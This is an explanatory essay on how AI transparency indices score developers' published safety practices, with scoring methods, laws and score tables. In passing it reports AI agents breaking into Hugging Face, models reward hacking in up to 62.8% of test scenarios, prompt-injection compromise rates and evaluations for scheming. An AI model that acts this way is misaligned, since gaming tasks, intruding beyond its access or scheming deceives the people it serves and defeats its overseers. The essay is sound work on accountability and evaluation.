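# How transparency indices should score published safety practices, and whether publication changes practice

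## What transparency indices are and what AI developers publish

A transparency index is a published ranking that scores organisations on what they disclose, using the same criteria for all of them. These criteria are called indicators. One example is whether an AI developer discloses who tested its model before release. Two such rankings cover the large AI developers. The latest *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 for what they disclose. The latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives nine developers letter grades for their safety practices.

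Stanford CRFM's stated aim in measuring transparency is to increase it. It is less clear that more transparency improves safety, and people who want to score developers disagree about what should earn points.

### How an index is made, and who might act on it

Compilers start by choosing indicators and deciding what a developer must do to meet each one. A developer can meet "describes its safety testing" with a paragraph of generalities, but far fewer developers will meet "names the outside testers and their level of access". The compilers then pick the developers and a cut-off date (3 June 2026 for the latest AI Safety Index), collect the developers' own documents, and write to the companies to fill the gaps. Stanford CRFM asks each company for a report against the indicators and compiles one itself if a company declines. The Future of Life Institute sends a survey on topics with little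 public information, such as protection for whistleblowers. Scorers then assess the evidence, and the compilers add up or average the results to produce the ranking.

Any of those choices can change the scores even when developers change nothing. Stanford CRFM changed its indicators for the first time in 2025, so the Brazilian magazine Exame advised caution in interpreting that year's fall in scores in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

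A score matters only if somebody acts on it, and the most visible reason to act is reputation. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reported that Anthropic ranked first in the latest AI Safety Index and described the industry as failing to deal with "existential" threats. A developer may act on its score to gain favorable coverage or avoid criticism.

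Customers can also use transparency indices. The magazine Exame gives the example of a law firm that summarises contracts with an AI tool and needs to know how the supplier stores the documents. An index can at least help the firm decide what to ask the supplier, but it will not show how good the tool is because, as the magazine points out, a system can perform well with little transparency.

An investor might read a low score as a warning of fines or lawsuits, and a safety researcher choosing between job offers might read it as a warning about the employer. Both readings are plausible, but they assume that the score shows how a developer behaves, which is disputed.

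*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, presents the Stanford index as a guide for policymakers because it identifies the kinds of disclosure that do not improve without a law. California's legislature reasoned in a similar way when it made some safety publications compulsory in 2025, finding that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers. However, its findings do not mention any index, so they are not evidence that a ranking influenced the lawmakers.

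### Four kinds of record

What developers publish about safety falls into four kinds of record: policies, staff, evaluations and incident findings.

A developer's main safety policy is its safety framework, which sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at set levels of danger. A framework consists largely of commitments, which are published statements that bind the organisation, strongly or weakly, to a practice. The Future of Life Institute credits the latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with new coverage of manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models that the company uses internally. The same assessment finds it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release against the wishes of its executives. A commitment to stop at a set level of danger is weaker if it is unclear who can enforce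 it.

Records about safety staff cover who is responsible for safety and what power they have. The clearest recent example is a board appointment. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the non-profit controlling the company would, within a year, add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 the non-profit appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page hostile to OpenAI's restructuring, concedes that this met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", because only two of the non-profit's 11 directors are now not on the company's board as well. Where a developer publishes nothing about staff, scorers have to decide what the missing information means. The Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but a reader outside the company cannot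 tell whether xAI has no such team or has one it does not describe.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers usually report them in a system card (also called a model card), a document released with a new model that describes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models can carry out AI research on their own and whether they scheme (pursue hidden aims). The Future of Life Institute calls these evaluations solid. But developers choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that almost all leading developers report results of capability tests, while reporting on safety, fairness and similar tests remains sparse.

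Incident findings are a developer's account of something that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published what it had learned the following month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Developers risk the most by publishing this kind of record, because they are admitting that something went wrong.

### Five things a score can measure

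An index can score any of these records on quite different criteria. The table uses as its example a whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can report dangers and commits the developer to protecting them when they do.

| What the score measures | What earns credit | Applied to a whistleblowing policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | The required information is public | The policy is on the developer's website |
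| Quality | Scorers judge the published practice to be good | The policy lets staff go to an outside body and forbids retaliation |
| Follow-through | Evidence that the developer did what its policy said | Staff who reported a danger got an answer and kept their jobs |
| Independent confirmation | A party with access to the records and no stake in the result examined the claim | An outside auditor read the case files |
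| Safety outcomes | Less harm, or systems that behave more safely | Dangerous faults came to light sooner and did less damage |

Presence scoring gives credit based on the first row alone, without judging the practice. Quality scoring and follow-through scoring correspond to the next two rows.

Meta shows how a developer can do well on one row of an index and badly on the next. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality, but says the company undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Whether the enforcement breaches the policy depends on the policy's wording, but an employee deciding whether to speak up will still take it into account. A scorer who read only the policy would have no reason to mark Meta down.

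If a developer writes in a system card that it completed every test its framework calls for, that is some evidence of follow-through, but it is only the developer's own word. Independent confirmation requires someone with no stake in the answer to examine the underlying records. Such people are hard to find because the field is small. For example, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests models from many developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan funds its public evaluations independently and controls its own findings. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also sits on the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit, and an OpenAI model came out best on one of the tracker's main tests. Nothing suggests that the result is wrong, but a strict definition of independence would exclude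 many of the people competent to do the checking.

The tracker measures how models behave, so it comes closer to safety outcomes than an index of documents can. It also shows how much an outcome score depends on the test, since no single grade for Google would convey its results on both reward hacking and prompt injection. On reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at a rate of 62.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time.

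Actual harm is even harder to score. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submitted cases by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. An OECD monitor that collects cases automatically from the news recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. These counts depend heavily on the method used, and a rise may reflect wider use of AI or more diligent reporting as well as worse practice.

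### What the law requires developers to publish

All four kinds of record were voluntary until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heavier duties fall on developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including their danger thresholds, use of outside assessors and internal governance. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model they must also publish, in a system card or another document, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent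 to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The developer still largely decides what the framework contains. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

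Incident findings stay out of public view. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the report is exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers also send the office summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months, and these are exempt too. From January 2027 the office will send anonymised and aggregated reports to the legislature and the governor each year. These may help lawmakers but will be of little use for an index, because they won't show which developer had which incident.

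New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the ten subjects almost word for word but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them, a phrase that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents to a state office within 72 hours, and these reports too are exempt from public disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation.

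Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used in training, among other duties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework and a report on each covered model for the EU's AI Office. They agree to publish summaries of these documents only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories tend to score a little higher on the Stanford index, Exame reports, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

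Developers in the United States can therefore still choose whether to publish full evaluation results rather than summaries, the size and resources of their safety teams, and any account of an incident. Those below the revenue threshold need not publish a framework at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, with similar measures in several other states. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

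Congress could still change this through the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors has since called for a version that lets stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Neither version was law at the end of November 2026. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California, by contrast, recommended further legislation on 18 November, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

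### Four views on scoring

Compulsory publication provides more material to score, but it doesn't settle what should earn a point. One view is that an index should count what developers publish, because anybody can repeat the count and get the same result. Another is that it should grade the quality of what they publish, because a developer can disclose a poor policy in full. A third is that it should test whether developers did what they said, because a good policy protects nobody if the company ignores it. The most demanding view is that an index should rank only what an independent party has checked, because developers supply most of the evidence behind every other kind of score.

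## Scoring whether information is published

One argument for presence scoring is that it relies only on what outsiders can know. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a whistleblowing policy, but not whether it has ever punished a whistleblower. A point for the policy therefore means only that the policy was published, which stays true even if the company later turns out to have treated its staff badly.

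People also agree more easily on narrow claims. Two experts might disagree about whether a developer's safety testing is adequate, but they will usually agree on whether the developer has named its outside testers. If the developer disputes its score, the scorer can point to the missing information, and the developer knows exactly what to publish to earn the point.

Stanford CRFM's index is the most developed attempt to score AI developers this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that two scorers working independently agreed 89.4% of the time, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Scorers awarding points at random, at the index's average rate, would agree a little over half the time.

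### From indicator to score

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are "upstream" and cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover how people use the model and how the company monitors and answers for it. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer. The notes on training compute, for example, require a developer to state the amount to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured it.

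The team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, keeping only nine unchanged and making several stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven agreed and had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. The team wrote reports itself for six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, have no score. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A company could therefore avoid a low score by declining, unless the team considered it important enough to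 score anyway.

For the six reports it wrote, the team searched the companies' websites, code repositories, system cards and regulatory filings, and ran an AI agent over the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on eight. People still made every scoring decision, and scorers mostly agree when they have the same evidence. But this result qualifies the claim that anybody can reproduce the scores, because people who search separately may well find different evidence.

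Two team members then scored every company on every indicator. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 decisions and settled these by discussion. That is nearly 11 disagreements per company, about the same as the gap in score between Anthropic in fourth place and OpenAI in seventh, so the middle ranks are much less secure than IBM's lead.

Finally, the team sent each company its draft scores. Companies had a week to give an initial response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Companies have good reason to contest points they lost but little reason to report points they didn't deserve, so this stage probably corrects more scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

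The team publishes each company's report with the answer, the score, the scorers' reason and the criterion side by side. This is useful because Stanford CRFM has partnerships with several of the companies it scores, including IBM, which ranked first. Anyone who suspects favouritism can check IBM's report and challenge individual points.

### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 under the old indicators. The last column below shows the total points on the ten indicators that cover risks and mitigations (the measures a developer takes to reduce those risks).

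| Company | Who wrote the report | Total (of 100) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Stanford team | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Stanford team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Company | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Stanford team | 26 | 0 |
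| Mistral | Stanford team | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Stanford team | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Stanford team | 14 | 0 |

The largest American frontier developers scored in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to stand out. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that similar companies face similar legal and competitive pressures.

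The total score is a poor guide to what a developer discloses about safety, because the index covers much more than safety. It has 12 indicators on how a company acquires its training data and nine on computing power, compared with five on risks. OpenAI came seventh overall but tied for second on risks and mitigations, while Writer came second overall but earned fewer than half of the ten points for risks and mitigations. Data and computing power are reasonable subjects for a transparency index, but a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk should look at the scores for individual topics.

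The scores are also becoming outdated, because they cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

### The indicators closest to safety practice

Only three companies (AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer) disclosed how they organise the staff who develop and deploy their flagship model. Five (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate the model's risks. Readers can look up a named evaluator or ask it questions, but a developer earns the point regardless of how much access the evaluator had or whether the developer acted on its findings.

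Only IBM met the indicator on reproducible risk evaluation, which requires a developer to publish the code and prompts others would need to repeat its tests. This indicator is probably the best answer to the complaint that presence scoring rewards paperwork. Scorers still check only whether material is public, but the material is what an outsider would need to test the developer's claims.

Two indicators cover incidents, one for security and one for misuse. IBM met both, since it earned all seven points for monitoring after release. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none of the seven, so at most nine companies met either indicator. The published subtotals imply that IBM and Anthropic earned the point for whistleblower protection and that Midjourney and xAI did not, so between two and 11 companies earned it.

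A company with a low score on incidents may still disclose them privately. The confidential incident reports that California requires, for example, earn no points. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour this sort of private disclosure. The non-profit runs its own presence count, which covers four practices, including incident reporting. It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

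### An example: enforcing a usage policy

All 13 companies publish a usage policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with a model. Two further indicators cover enforcement. A company earns the first by disclosing how it enforces the policy and the second by publishing enforcement statistics.

In its disclosure for the 2024 index, OpenAI explained that it used automated classifiers and human reviewers to find misuse, and that it could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke the rules. This description covers OpenAI's enforcement methods but not how many users it had banned.

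Enforcement statistics give readers some evidence that a developer enforces its policy, although the developer reports the figures itself. Suppose a developer reports that it banned 40,000 accounts in three months. Readers can't tell whether that is a good result. If the number doubles in the next quarter, users may be behaving worse or the developer may be catching more of them. To tell which, readers would also need figures such as how many accounts the developer reviewed and how much misuse it estimates it missed.

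Anthropic was the only company to earn every point on usage policies, including both for enforcement. Meta earned neither enforcement point for Llama 4, even though Wan and colleagues cite the enforcement statistics Meta publishes for its social networks as an example of good disclosure. Meta's lack of disclosure is partly excusable because Llama 4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it themselves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers of such models often have no practical way to monitor how others use them. But Meta could have stated that it lacked this information, and the index's rules allow a point for a clear statement of that kind.

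### Full marks for a poor practice

The most common objection to presence scoring is that a company can disclose something bad and earn full marks. For example, one of the index's indicators covers the pay, location and labour protections of the people who produce training data. Under the index's rules, a developer can earn that point by disclosing that it is not aware of their conditions.

Safety results are scored the same way. IBM published its model's scores on a set of risk tests, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is better). IBM would have earned the same point if both scores had been 0.3. It earned at least five other points for saying that it doesn't do something, such as train its models on customers' prompts.

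Defenders of presence scoring can reply that this is how the index is supposed to work. A company that admits it knows nothing about its data workers gives its critics new information, and a company that publishes a bad test result lets customers judge it for themselves. If scorers denied these companies the point, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about the practices outsiders most need to know about.

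This reply is persuasive only if the disclosures contain real information, and many don't. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But many of the safety sections relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. An index that gave a point for having a safety section would give one for most of these models, including many whose sections contained little information.

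The Stanford team responds to this problem by writing stricter indicators. This helps, but presence scorers still have to judge quality when they decide that code and prompts earn a point and a general warning does not. The advantage is that they decide this once, before scoring begins, and apply the same rule to everyone.

### How much of the score is effort?

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the Stanford team wrote averaged 25. A critic could conclude that the index mainly measures willingness to fill in a long questionnaire.

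Some of the gap comes from new disclosures. A company can put information in its report that it never published anywhere else, such as an organisation chart, which the team could not have found by searching. Some of the gap probably comes from the kind of company that agrees to take part. To separate the two, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something the team could find anyway, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. The gap is much smaller where writing a report gives no advantage, which suggests that effort matters a good deal, but six indicators and 13 companies are too few to show how much.

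The averages also depend heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged only 36.5. Anthropic scored higher than all four with a report that the team wrote, although Anthropic's staff engaged extensively with the team during the reply stage. Wan and colleagues also note that 59% of the upstream indicators were met only by company-written reports. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because IBM earned every upstream point, so the 59% includes any indicator that IBM alone met.

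Defenders of a transparency index can fairly argue that effort is part of what it should reward, because the public benefits from published information whether or not a questionnaire prompted it. But the score is misleading as a measure of how careful a company is, because a cautious developer with no staff to spare for the questionnaire could easily score below a careless one with a diligent policy team.

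### Who can disclose cheaply

Another objection is that transparency burdens some companies more than others. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues think business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises its Granite models as trustworthy and uses its transparency score to promote them. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company points out that it beat the next-best model by 23 points.

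IBM probably also has less to hide from competitors than a frontier developer does. It estimates that developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.3 × 10^24 computing operations, about a nineteenth of the threshold that California's law sets for a single model. Google declines to publish its compute figures, saying they could help competitors work out its methods.

Open-weight developers also have an advantage, because anyone can inspect much of what they would otherwise have to disclose. They averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for developers that keep their weights private.

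These advantages explain only part of the differences in scores. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored 39. Three of the five open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged about 30, below the average for closed developers, while Writer scored 72 with a closed model. Google, Meta and xAI did not name an outside evaluator, although doing so gives away few trade secrets. Commercial incentives therefore excuse a low score on training data more than a low score on risk evaluation.

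### Scoring documentation automatically

The 2025 Stanford index took its team a year. Using language models to read and score the documentation is much cheaper. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for a model's public documentation, including its system card, and passes what it finds to three language models. Each one labels every topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. The researchers scored 50 models this way for less than $3 in total.

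They also weighted the topics by importance, so that safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, make up 45% of the score. The largest gap was in documentation of deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 points out of a possible 200.

This approach uses only what an ordinary outsider could find, so developers gain no advantage by writing a special report for the scorers. It is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a developer releases a new system card. But majority voting corrects one model's mistake only if the other two don't make it. The Stanford team found that its own agent often returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and that it took an expert to tell the difference. If automated scores start to matter, developers will also have an incentive to write documentation that language models rate highly, whether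 or not it helps readers.

The two methods rank xAI very differently. It came joint last in the Stanford index, with 14 points, but is among the leaders in the Atlas, with about 80%. Both results could be accurate. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, a later model than the one Stanford scored, and found that it concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. These topics earn many points in the Atlas, while hardware and energy use, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing that met Stanford's criteria, earn very few. Anyone can recount the points, but xAI's rank depends on which disclosures the compilers chose to count.

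## Grading the quality of published practices and combining the grades

Five of the nine developers in the latest AI Safety Index have published a safety framework. An index that only counted frameworks would give all five the same score. The experts who graded them for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and tiers of risk. They found some useful thresholds in xAI's, but no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

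The case for quality scoring is that a weak policy should earn fewer points than a strong one. If both earn the same, a developer that wants points has no reason to write the strong policy, which takes more work and restricts the developer more.

This argument gets stronger as publication becomes compulsory. Under a law like California's, a point for having a framework will increasingly show only which developers the law covers. Scorers who check only whether a practice is published can write narrower indicators, as the Stanford team did, but they can't tell from publication alone whether a danger threshold is low enough. That depends on the danger, the model and the other safeguards, so an expert has to judge it.

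Graders can also consider how one fact affects the significance of another. OpenAI would get credit for its Safety Advisory Group in a count of disclosures, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI's framework because the company's leadership can override the group.

The drawback is that readers have to trust the graders, so it matters who the graders are, what evidence they saw and how the compilers combined their opinions.

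### How the AI Safety Index produces its grades

The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its winter 2025 edition and added two to the current harms domain, covering major safety incidents and military use.

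Some of these indicators measure something other than quality. Several information-sharing indicators are close to presence scoring, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) or has signed the EU's code of practice. One gives credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The current harms domain includes models' results on safety benchmarks, which are closer to outcomes. One governance indicator is based on how a company has treated whistleblowers, which measures follow-through. The overall grade mixes all of these, so the domain grades are more useful to a reader who cares about only one of them.

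The institute's staff gather the evidence from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey. For this edition, the staff also asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to the outsiders who test their models, so that reviewers could judge how independent the testing was. The staff cannot verify companies' official reports, so they assume the reports are truthful.

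Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. The letters correspond to numbers on the American grade-point scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

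Suppose three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C- for governance. Those grades are worth 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7, so the company's governance score would be their average, 2.33, which would count for one sixth of its overall score.

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks whistleblowing matters more than corporate structure can grade accordingly. This is a sensible use of experts, but two reviewers can disagree because they read the evidence differently or because they care about different indicators, and the average grade doesn't show which. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential. This probably helps reviewers to be frank, but it prevents outsiders from working out how often the reviewers agreed, whereas the Stanford team published its rate of agreement.

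Comparisons between domains are less reliable than comparisons between companies because different reviewers graded different domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades in the index. Companies may well be worst at it, but the reviewers who graded it may also have been stricter. Strictness matters much less when comparing two companies within a domain, if the same reviewers graded both.

The domains do have fixed weights of one sixth each. If reviewers treated all the indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score, and each information sharing indicator one sixtieth. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so that topic would account for an eighth of the score, three times as much as a company's strategy for existential safety.

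### The summer 2026 grades

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
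| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have lower overall grades than in the winter edition, and Meta has a higher one. These differences may reflect changes in practice, but they may also reflect the panel's new member or the two indicators added to the current harms domain.

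The reviewers' written reasons are more useful than the letter grades because a developer can act on specific criticism. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, but for different reasons. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, while one praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. Google DeepMind's reporting was slightly less detailed. The reviewers also found that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful.

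The grades for current harms depend heavily on what the institute decided to include. Reviewers thought serious harm occurred in practice despite good benchmark results. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors, and Meta over its record on child safety, which led to a $375 million jury finding.

Including military use is more contested, because some readers will see it as a harm and others as legitimate national defence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel was criticising changes in companies' policies, and that its criticism is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

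Missing information also makes quality hard to grade. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others observed that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. To reduce this problem for Chinese companies, it gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they don't assume a company with few voluntary policies is doing nothing. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but still got a D- in the frameworks domain, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their dedicated safety teams.

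### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which releases open-weight models and was new to the index, came last. It told AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that the criteria do not suit its approach to developing models. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told AFP that he was very disappointed by Mistral's result and that the company had not answered the survey despite repeated requests.

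The objection has some merit. For example, one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). A developer has little control over this once people have downloaded the model. The three Chinese companies in the index also produce open models, and they too finished in the bottom half.

Most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with its models being open. A company with open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models and published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral among six companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published one. Mistral also did poorly on safety benchmarks, which test open and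 closed models alike.

The institute could exempt open developers from the indicators they cannot meet. That would be fair if the grade is meant to show how responsibly a company acts given its approach. But if the grade is meant to show how well the public is protected, an exemption would hide a difference in risk, because a model is easier to misuse when anyone can remove its safeguards.

### Scoring frameworks against a detailed rubric

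Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but its own panel does the grading. The two organisations therefore examine similar documents under similar headings but score them very differently.

SaferAI originally scored companies out of five on all their public documents. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of that system, describes a grade above four as strong risk management and reports that every company fell far short of it. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only safety frameworks, on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues apply 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. They ignored system cards and research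 papers because these may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework is a commitment to keep doing it.

The criteria derive from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them to an acceptable level) and governance. One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least qualitatively, for every risk. To meet it, the company's framework must clearly state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. For cyberattacks, this could be an amount of economic damage, and for biological weapons, a number of deaths. A description of an unacceptable scenario would also count.

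Each criterion receives one of seven scores:

| Score | What the framework contains |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial coverage, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderate coverage, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

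Firm language such as "we will pause" scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider pausing". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. Many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

Unlike the AI Safety Index, the rubric fixes the weight of every criterion in advance. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a table from an earlier edition with the same structure, risk identification makes up 25% of the total. Classifying known risks makes up 40% of that, and half of that 40% depends on whether the company justifies leaving risks out. That criterion is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5% of the total.

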